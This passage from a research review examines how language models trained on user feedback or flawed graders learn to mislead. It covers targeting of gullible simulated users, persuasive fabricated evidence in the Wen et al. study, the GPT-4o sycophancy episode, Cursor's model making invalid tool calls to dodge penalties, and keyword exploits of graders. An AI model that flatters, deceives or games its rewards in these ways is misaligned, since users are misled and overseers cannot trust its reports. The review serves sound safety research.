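|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Character traits in the notes | −0.84 |
| Action advice | Writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Writing style | +0.72 |

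Larger models targeted users less in therapy talk and more in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. They told the model that it was a therapy chatbot, added notes about vulnerable users and then removed the differences in writing style. The correlation between model size and targeting came close to the one in therapy talk only after all three changes. Larger models seem to become more careful when the prompt openly describes a vulnerable person, but they are also better at learning to exploit a hint in the person's writing. This fits the earlier finding that the policy learned faster from a favourite colour than from a note about gullibility.

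Several of the larger chatbot models showed little or no targeting in therapy talk, which makes the original result look less general. The training method may explain some of the difference. Group relative policy optimisation compared five answers to the same message, so a model that never wrote a harmful answer could not learn to write more of them. The original method selected the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so a single unusual answer could become a positive example. Safety training also mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it developed large gaps in therapy talk, while chatbot models of the same size did not.

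It was hard to predict which models would learn to target users. Most safety benchmarks were little help, as were differences in how the models treated the two groups before training. A standard sycophancy test did predict targeting in action advice, where more sycophantic models developed larger gaps, but it did not reliably predict targeting in the other two settings.

### How realistic were the users?

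Neither study used ratings from real people during training. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models to collect feedback from people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of people rewarded harmful answers. Those people might want validation, judge only the short-term effect, be unable to see what the chatbot did, or want to corrupt the model. For evidence from people, they cite Wen and colleagues' study of paid evaluators.

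It is plausible that a minority of real users are easily manipulated. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbot advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing an inferior option at least fivefold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the training caused the behaviour.

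Their reply is less convincing about the precision of the simulated users' ratings. In Eshuijs and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B played the users, and the researchers later had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate a sample of the same answers in the same role. The two models' ratings were within one point of each other on the ten-point scale for only 12 per cent of the answers. The harm scores were more reliable. When three of the researchers rated 150 answers, the automated judge agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with one another.

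The more serious weakness is that the researchers wrote the cue into the 2 per cent experiment, using notes that clearly distinguished gullible users from independent ones. Real users' notes may not separate the two groups so well, and when exploitable users are rare, a weak cue isn't enough. A developer could measure the strength of the cue without training a policy. It could take answers that independent reviewers had found harmful and test how well users' notes and earlier messages predicted who had given those answers a thumbs up.

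## Real people as raters: hurried evaluators and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers can know in advance which bad answers simulated users will accept, but not which ones real people will. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by having people check a model's answers from before and after its training.

### Judging answers against the clock

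The study used two tasks. In the reading task, the model was given a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests.

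Wen and colleagues had a reliable standard for both tasks. Several readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a correct program had to pass every test for its problem.

The hurried evaluators only measured the effect of training, and the reward came from other sources. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. For programming, they used a simple grader that passed any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The grader's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as closely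 as one evaluator's did with another's (0.63).

The table compares the evaluators' verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after RLHF. The false-positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| | Reading, trained on judged arguments | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| False-positive rate (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |
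| Wrong verdicts of either kind (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF (%) | 71 | 76 | 90 |

Actual correctness barely changed, but a developer who relied on the evaluators would have concluded that programming had improved by 14 points. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

When Wen and colleagues read the answers, they found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of those tests, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first one. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test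 the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the official ones, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program.

The evaluators got worse even though they kept trying. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The researchers had also screened out the weakest candidates, including people who blindly agreed with the model.

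The policy also could not have targeted particular evaluators, because it had no information about who would check an answer and the researchers assigned questions at random. Since most evaluators got worse, the policy had probably found weaknesses that most of them shared.

As a check, the researchers trained another set of models that were rewarded for true correctness. Correctness rose, and the evaluators' false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the first set. This suggests that the flawed rewards made wrong answers more convincing, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

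### The missing passage

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this after reviewing the code and re-running one of the reading experiments. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users, and the three don't doubt that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object to how the experiment produced the effect.

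They found two problems with the reading task. First, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86 to 88 per cent of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward model received none of the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct, though it could still reward arguments that sounded good.

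When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the Arena reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, matching the original pattern. The trained policies had also stopped choosing usefully between the answers and gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The team then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

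This is strong evidence that the reading result depended on the set-up, but weaker evidence about the exact cause. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking, meaning a rise in reward without better work, entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again in a control run and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling as it had with the original code. So the newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference.

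Chandna and colleagues also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy went down. The original claim was that people approved of more answers while correctness stayed about the same, and a policy that earns more reward at chance accuracy might have that effect. They had no human evaluators, so their control run can't show whether such a policy does.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people short of time can't check a long document either, so a reward model without access to the passage is a fair stand-in for them. They added that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor deliberately rewarded deception. They accepted that the line between intended and unintended effects is open to debate.

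The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Many real raters judge an answer without reading the source, but a developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally let the model read it. A policy that can't read the document has little to gain except by guessing persuasively. The paper also doesn't mention the truncation.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward also resembled how real raters checked programs, since the students in the pilot had used two or three easy tests.

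The evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, and that finding is not in dispute. But at least for reading, the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF would have had the same effect.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues note that models in commercial use have learned from users' ratings, not from paid annotators' verdicts, to mislead people. The best-known case of training on users' ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, when the service had 500 million weekly users.

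OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

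OpenAI said the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its short explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, it said the update had combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the training data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

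An added reward can do this even if the primary one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering answer ahead by 1. If users' ratings get a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest answer's lead is

$$0.5\,(1-w) - w = 0.5 - 1.5w$$

| Share of weight on users' ratings | Honest answer's lead | Effect on the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ |
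|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Multiplies the odds of honesty by 148 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Multiplies the odds of honesty by 7 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | Multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7 |

The lead disappears when the share reaches one third. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight could therefore look harmless when a developer tests them separately, but lead the model to flatter users when combined. OpenAI reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but it has not published the real weights.

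### What the pre-release tests showed

The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, including fixed sets of questions and A/B tests. In the A/B tests, a small number of users got the new model, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

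OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the metrics. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

Press reporting describes a sharper internal disagreement. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), by Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times*, examined how the company handled the episode and drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

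The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this problem because they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. The expert testers worked from OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so they had a standard that did not come from users.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it approves releases. It promised to block a launch over problems in areas such as deception and personality even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users opt in to early testing. It also promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

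Unlike experiments with simulated users, this case involves real users and a widely used product, but the evidence about the cause is much weaker. OpenAI published no measurements and didn't report retraining the model without the ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

The case also does not show that the model singled out particular users, as the policy in the simulated therapy conversations did with 2 per cent of users. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could in principle have given the model the cues to do so. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The known facts fit a simpler account, in which feedback from users as a group penalised flattery less than the primary signal did, and the update gave that feedback more weight.

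### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has measured the trade-off that OpenAI could only infer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a message. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Helpfulness and safety, both judged by paid annotators, kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

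| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The 28 per cent gain in hearts is statistically solid but small in absolute terms. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

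The goodbyes show how a policy can go wrong even when no user rates carelessly. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned this association, so the policy learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

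Hearts also conflicted more directly with the safety rules. Users seldom give one to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem. If a developer lowers the relative weight of that safety reward, the reward based on hearts will not compensate.

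### Why a thumbs-up is a poor training target

A later report from Meta reaches a more cautious conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict several user reactions, including the thumbs-up, and decided that these were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

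- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model of their ratings favours long answers over questions.
- They often give it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
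- A rating may reflect how the user felt about earlier messages more than the quality of the last one.

Ratings are more generous for some uses than for others, which resembles Ruth's leniency on sports supplements but comes from thousands of users. When training compares several answers to the same message, the policy benefits from this leniency only if an answer can steer the conversation towards a more generously rated topic.

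A failed release also influenced the decision. A reward model for conversations from real users rated the twelfth version's answers above those of the previous version in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but a second reward model, for conversations from internal testing, did so in only 43.7 per cent. When Meta released the twelfth version, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9 per cent. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, so this failure can't be blamed on thumbs-up ratings alone. But the gap between the two reward models was a usable warning, and Nie and colleagues now treat such a gap, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a sign that the model is exploiting a reward model's mistakes. They still use predicted thumbs-ups to help choose example answers for the model to imitate.

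### Learning from programmers at work

The company Cursor uses real people's reactions far more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that learns from how users respond to its work, with a new version as often as every five hours. In one A/B test, users kept 2.3 per cent more of the model's edits in their code and sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

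The model also learned to exploit two gaps in the scoring. It edits files and runs commands by calling software tools in a set format, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

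In Meta's experiment with hearts, by contrast, the policy learned to ask fewer questions. In both cases the habit came from how the company turned behaviour into a score, and stricter or more consistent users would not have prevented it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when the raters are people trying to get work done. That is plausible for code, because a user who keeps a faulty edit has to work with it and may discover the fault within the hour. But being able to run the code isn't enough to catch its faults. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run every program they judged, and they still accepted almost half of the faulty ones written by the model after its training.

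## Graders that err at random and graders that err in a pattern

Researchers can program a grader to make one particular mistake at a fixed rate, which they can't make real users do. They take a grader that has the right answers, change some of its verdicts and train a policy on the altered verdicts. They then use the original grader to measure how well the policy actually performs.

### How random errors weaken the reward

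Suppose a grader makes random errors, with a false-positive rate of $f$ and a false-negative rate of $m$. Let $r$ be the correct score, 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. A good answer then scores $1-m$ on average and a bad one scores $f$, so

$$E[\text{score}] = f + (1-f-m)\,r$$

The first term is the same for every answer. Group relative policy optimisation compares each score with the mean of its group, so that term cancels out. What remains is the correct score multiplied by

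$$J = 1 - f - m$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. A grader that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a $J$ of 0, and one that accepts bad answers more often than good ones has a negative $J$.

Suppose a grader scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, but accepts 10 per cent of bad answers and rejects 20 per cent of good ones. Good answers then score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7, compared with 1 for a grader that makes no errors. If half the answers in a large group are good, the mean score is 0.45, and good answers average 0.35 above it instead of 0.5. Swapping the two error rates raises both averages by 0.1 but leaves the gap at 0.7.

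The algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so false positives do more damage than false negatives while most of a policy's answers are still wrong. When half of the answers are good, the standard deviation hardly changes, and the gap in advantage between good and bad answers is about 70 per cent of what a perfect grader would give. When only one answer in ten is good, the gap is 56 per cent with the original error rates and 47 per cent with the rates swapped.

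### Above, at and below zero

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens over many updates. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each update and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Apart from $J$, every quantity in the formula is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Bad answers become rarer if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, there is no systematic change. Nothing changes either if the policy never produces a good answer, because there is nothing to reinforce.

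Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each of its programs against a set of tests and flipped the verdict at random, at rates they chose. They then measured its accuracy on 594 other problems without flipping any verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of those problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training (%) |
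|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

With a $J$ of 0.7, the model made 73 per cent of the improvement it made with a perfect grader. With a $J$ of −0.1, it lost almost all of its original ability. Part of that loss may have come from answers that grew too long, because the training software cut them off and scored them as zero.

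The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the late stages of training, but that formula predicts better results from a grader with no false negatives. A more likely explanation is that the untrained model got seven problems in eight wrong, and false positives weaken the signal most when most answers are wrong.

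### Delay or permanent loss?

The model predicts that random errors slow a policy's learning but don't change what it eventually learns, as long as $J$ is above zero. Training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 would take about twice as many updates as training with a perfect one. But developers stop training at some point. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 updates and leave open whether the runs with errors would have caught up.

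They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With it, the policy settles where the penalty balances the pull of the reward. A smaller $J$ weakens that pull, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy that further training can't raise.

Random grading errors can lower accuracy substantially under a fixed budget. In a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used such a budget and a drift penalty. That study left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy by about 6 points, so some of the loss may have come from the training method.

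Some models tolerate far more errors than others. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40 per cent of questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without errors. Training failed when they reversed 50 per cent, where $J$ is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero accuracy with 30 per cent reversed, even though a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

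Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "we know that" and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined as the model kept rechecking its reasoning until it reached its length limit. Qwen must therefore have known most of the mathematics already. A model that has to learn an unfamiliar rule from its rewards may not tolerate errors in those rewards as well as Qwen did.

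### Errors that affect several answers at once

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all the answers to a question together, because they expected errors in single answers to have little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of error on Python problems and found that errors in single answers lowered the score more. Without errors, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900, meaning roughly that its programs passed 90 per cent of the tests. It reached 0.891 when they reversed the rewards for 10 per cent of groups, each containing all the answers to a question, and 0.864 when they reversed the rewards for 10 per cent of individual answers. $J$ was 0.8 in both cases. The second figure comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

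Reversing every grade in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)A$, so the policy still moves in the right direction on average whenever $q$ is below one half. An error in grading a single answer can create a difference where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are correct, accepting all of them or rejecting all of them gives each an advantage of zero, but rejecting only one gives that answer an advantage of about −2.6. This may be why individual errors do more harm, although Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have established the reason.

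Errors that affect whole groups can also differ in how often they reverse the training signal, even when they weaken it equally on average. Suppose a grader sometimes rejects all the good answers in a group and sometimes accepts all the bad ones, each 20 per cent of the time. If both mistakes always happen together, the advantages are correct in 80 per cent of groups and reversed in 20 per cent. If they happen independently, the advantages are correct in 64 per cent of groups and reversed in 4 per cent. In the remaining 32 per cent, all the answers get the same score and the policy learns nothing. The average signal is 60 per cent of its full strength in both cases.

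Real graders' errors do cluster. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used rule-based graders to score 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such answers are worth as much as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones for averaging out the grader's errors. The correlation was strong for answers containing square roots and near zero for answers with units, where the grader only has to ignore some formatting. Some of it may reflect the difficulty of the questions, because a hard question can cause trouble for all eight answers. Xin didn't train a policy, so the effect on learning is unknown. But methods that correct the reward for known error rates usually assume that errors are independent.

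### Planting errors in a perfect grader

A real grader's error rate can change as the policy changes. Plesner and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the Python tests with a judge, a small language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The judge's scores rose during training, while the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a larger judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. The experiment can't show which of the judge's mistakes the policy exploited, if any, because the researchers didn't choose those mistakes.

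Egashira and colleagues added faults of their choosing, one at a time, to a grader of arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark perfectly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates each. Every update used 64 new questions, with four answers to each.

Some of the planted errors were random and others followed a rule. One grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, as an overly tolerant grader might. Another accepted any answer containing a certain word, because researchers had found that a single word can fool a language-model judge. Other graders rejected correct answers for their format or language.

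Egashira and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes:

- Ideal: the grader makes almost no errors, and accuracy rises as far as it can.
- Delayed: accuracy rises more slowly but ends at about the same level.
- Plateau: accuracy improves and then stalls at a lower level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, in some cases to almost nothing.

The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6 per cent correctly and OLMo 16.2 per cent, with the same sampling settings as in training.

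| What the grader did wrong | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejected a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
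| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

"Delayed" is a generous label for OLMo's 80.0 per cent, which was still well below 93.5 when training ended. Even so, random errors did much less damage than patterned ones. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 percentage points. The grader that accepted "python" made very few mistakes at first, because the word was rare, but it destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Its $J$ was close to 1 at the start of training, so a developer who measured only $J$ would have preferred it to the random grader.

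The same pattern of plateaus and collapse appeared across three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why one keyword stalls learning and another destroys it

When a grader accepts every answer that contains a certain word, training makes that word more common, along with whatever tends to appear with it. "Certainly" appeared with ordinary arithmetic, so the policy learned to open with the word and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. When the word was "Python", which appeared with computer code, the policy learned to write code, which it couldn't run, and to make up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

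Once every answer contains the word, every answer passes, so all the advantages are zero. The policy with "Certainly" then stops improving but keeps the arithmetic it has learned. The policy with "python" has already replaced its arithmetic with made-up output, and training can no longer restore it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this link with what they call conditional advantage. For a pattern such as a word or phrase, they take the $n$ answers that contain it and average the advantages, $a_1$ to $a_n$, that a perfect grader would have given them:

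$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

In a group where half of the answers are good, a perfect grader gives each good answer an advantage of 1 and each bad one an advantage of −1. Suppose ten answers from such groups end with "check with your pharmacist". If seven of them are good because they cite a source for the dose, and three are bad because they don't, the conditional advantage of the phrase is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. If only three cite a source, it is −0.4, and a grader that is lenient towards the phrase would also encourage unsourced doses.

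To test the idea, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5 to 15 per cent of its answers. They trained a separate copy of the model for each phrase, with a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the range of results.

| Phrase the grader accepted | Conditional advantage | Share of answers with the phrase before training | Share of answers correct after training |
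|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage but opposite results. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" was half as common. While that phrase was still rare, the policy got more reward from correct answers, which seldom contained it, so it became even rarer and did no harm. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage can start out rare, because it spreads as the policy learns to answer correctly, and it then causes a plateau.

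To predict the outcome, a developer therefore needs to know how often the policy produces the pattern and what accompanies it. A related measure, exposure, multiplies how often a policy produces a type of bad answer by how often the grader accepts it. Egashira and colleagues could calculate conditional advantage because they had a perfect grader. Without one, a developer would need a carefully graded sample of answers.

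The starting model also matters. When the researchers began with a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, and the faulty grader did no damage.

A stricter grader can produce a less accurate model. The grader that accepted near misses did so both above and below the right answer. The researchers then tried versions that accepted them on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. Accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

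### When the grader is too strict

False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme test where the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Both models started out answering almost entirely in English, so the false-negative rate was close to 1 and $J$ was close to 0. If the errors had been random, the models would have learned almost nothing.

Instead, both models got around the rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that caused errors in the language-identification software. The false-negative rate then fell quickly and accuracy rose, although later than usual.

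This works only if the policy can reach a good answer that the grader accepts. If the grader rejects every answer about a subject, the policy gets no useful signal there and can't improve. The workaround may also be unwelcome. A user who asked for a sum in English wouldn't want the answer in Chinese, but the reward didn't discourage it.

One grading error can change the effect of another. When a grader rejected English answers and also accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped using the word. The errors only delayed Qwen's training, whereas OLMo's accuracy collapsed under the same grader.

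### A pattern that was hard to exploit

A systematic error isn't always easy to exploit. In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues describe graders that accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range. A model that could control the length of its answers would have passed every time. In most versions, however, the false-positive rate stayed below 30 per cent throughout training, and the errors only delayed learning. This is probably because hitting a particular length is harder for a model than adding a word.

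Wider ranges were easier to hit, as were ranges around 300, which was close to where the models' answer length settled when they trained with a perfect grader. In some of these cases, the false-positive rate rose to about 50 per cent and accuracy began to level off. Even this error was harmless only while the accepted answers were hard for the policy to produce.

### Using a perfect grader some of the time

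A perfect grader may be too expensive to use throughout training, so Egashira and colleagues alternated one with a faulty grader to test whether occasional use would help.

| Error in the other grader | Perfect grader on every 10th update | Perfect grader on every 2nd update |
|---|---|---|
| One that had caused a plateau | Mostly removed the plateau, leaving a delay | Also left only a delay |
| One that had caused a collapse | Accuracy still collapsed, slightly later | Prevented the collapse |

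In most cases, the policy kept the pattern that fooled the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct work, so that its answers passed both graders. Because the faulty grader then accepted everything, its updates had no effect, and the policy learned only from the perfect grader.

If the same happened with the dose rule, the policy would keep adding "check with your pharmacist" but would also cite its sources. Most users would accept that. However, the policy would still have learned how to pass without a source, and it could go back to doing so if the careful checks stopped. Egashira and colleagues didn't test what happens after the perfect grader is removed.

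### How general is the contrast?

Gupta and Joshi find a similar contrast across the studies they survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. This also happened with judges whose weaknesses nobody had planted. One judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and the policy trained against it eventually wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of cases. Accuracy collapsed in five of ten runs against another judge, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

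The survey adds a middle category of systematic errors that a policy can't exploit. For example, incomplete tests for Python problems raised training scores by about 8 points, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. Such errors can still harm performance. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones, the average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Random errors at the same rate would be a poor guide to that drop, because the wrong answers followed the model's own mistakes.

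Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting bad answers. A developer who switches from a program to a judge when moving from mathematics to open-ended questions may therefore replace errors that slow training with errors that the model being trained can exploit.

The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Results from Qwen can be misleading on this question. In one experiment, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and another version of OLMo improved little or got worse with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi list several competing explanations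 for Qwen's improvement, including that the model had already seen the test problems.

There is also no theory like that of $J$ for errors that a policy can exploit. Conditional advantage helps explain the results on one arithmetic task, but no formula predicts how far accuracy will fall with a new grader.

### What this means for human raters

The calculation of $J$ applies to anyone who marks single answers as good or bad, as long as the errors really are random. A similar result holds when raters choose between two answers. If a rater picks the wrong answer by accident with probability $e$, a preference that should win with probability $w$ wins with probability

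$$e + (1-2e)\,w$$

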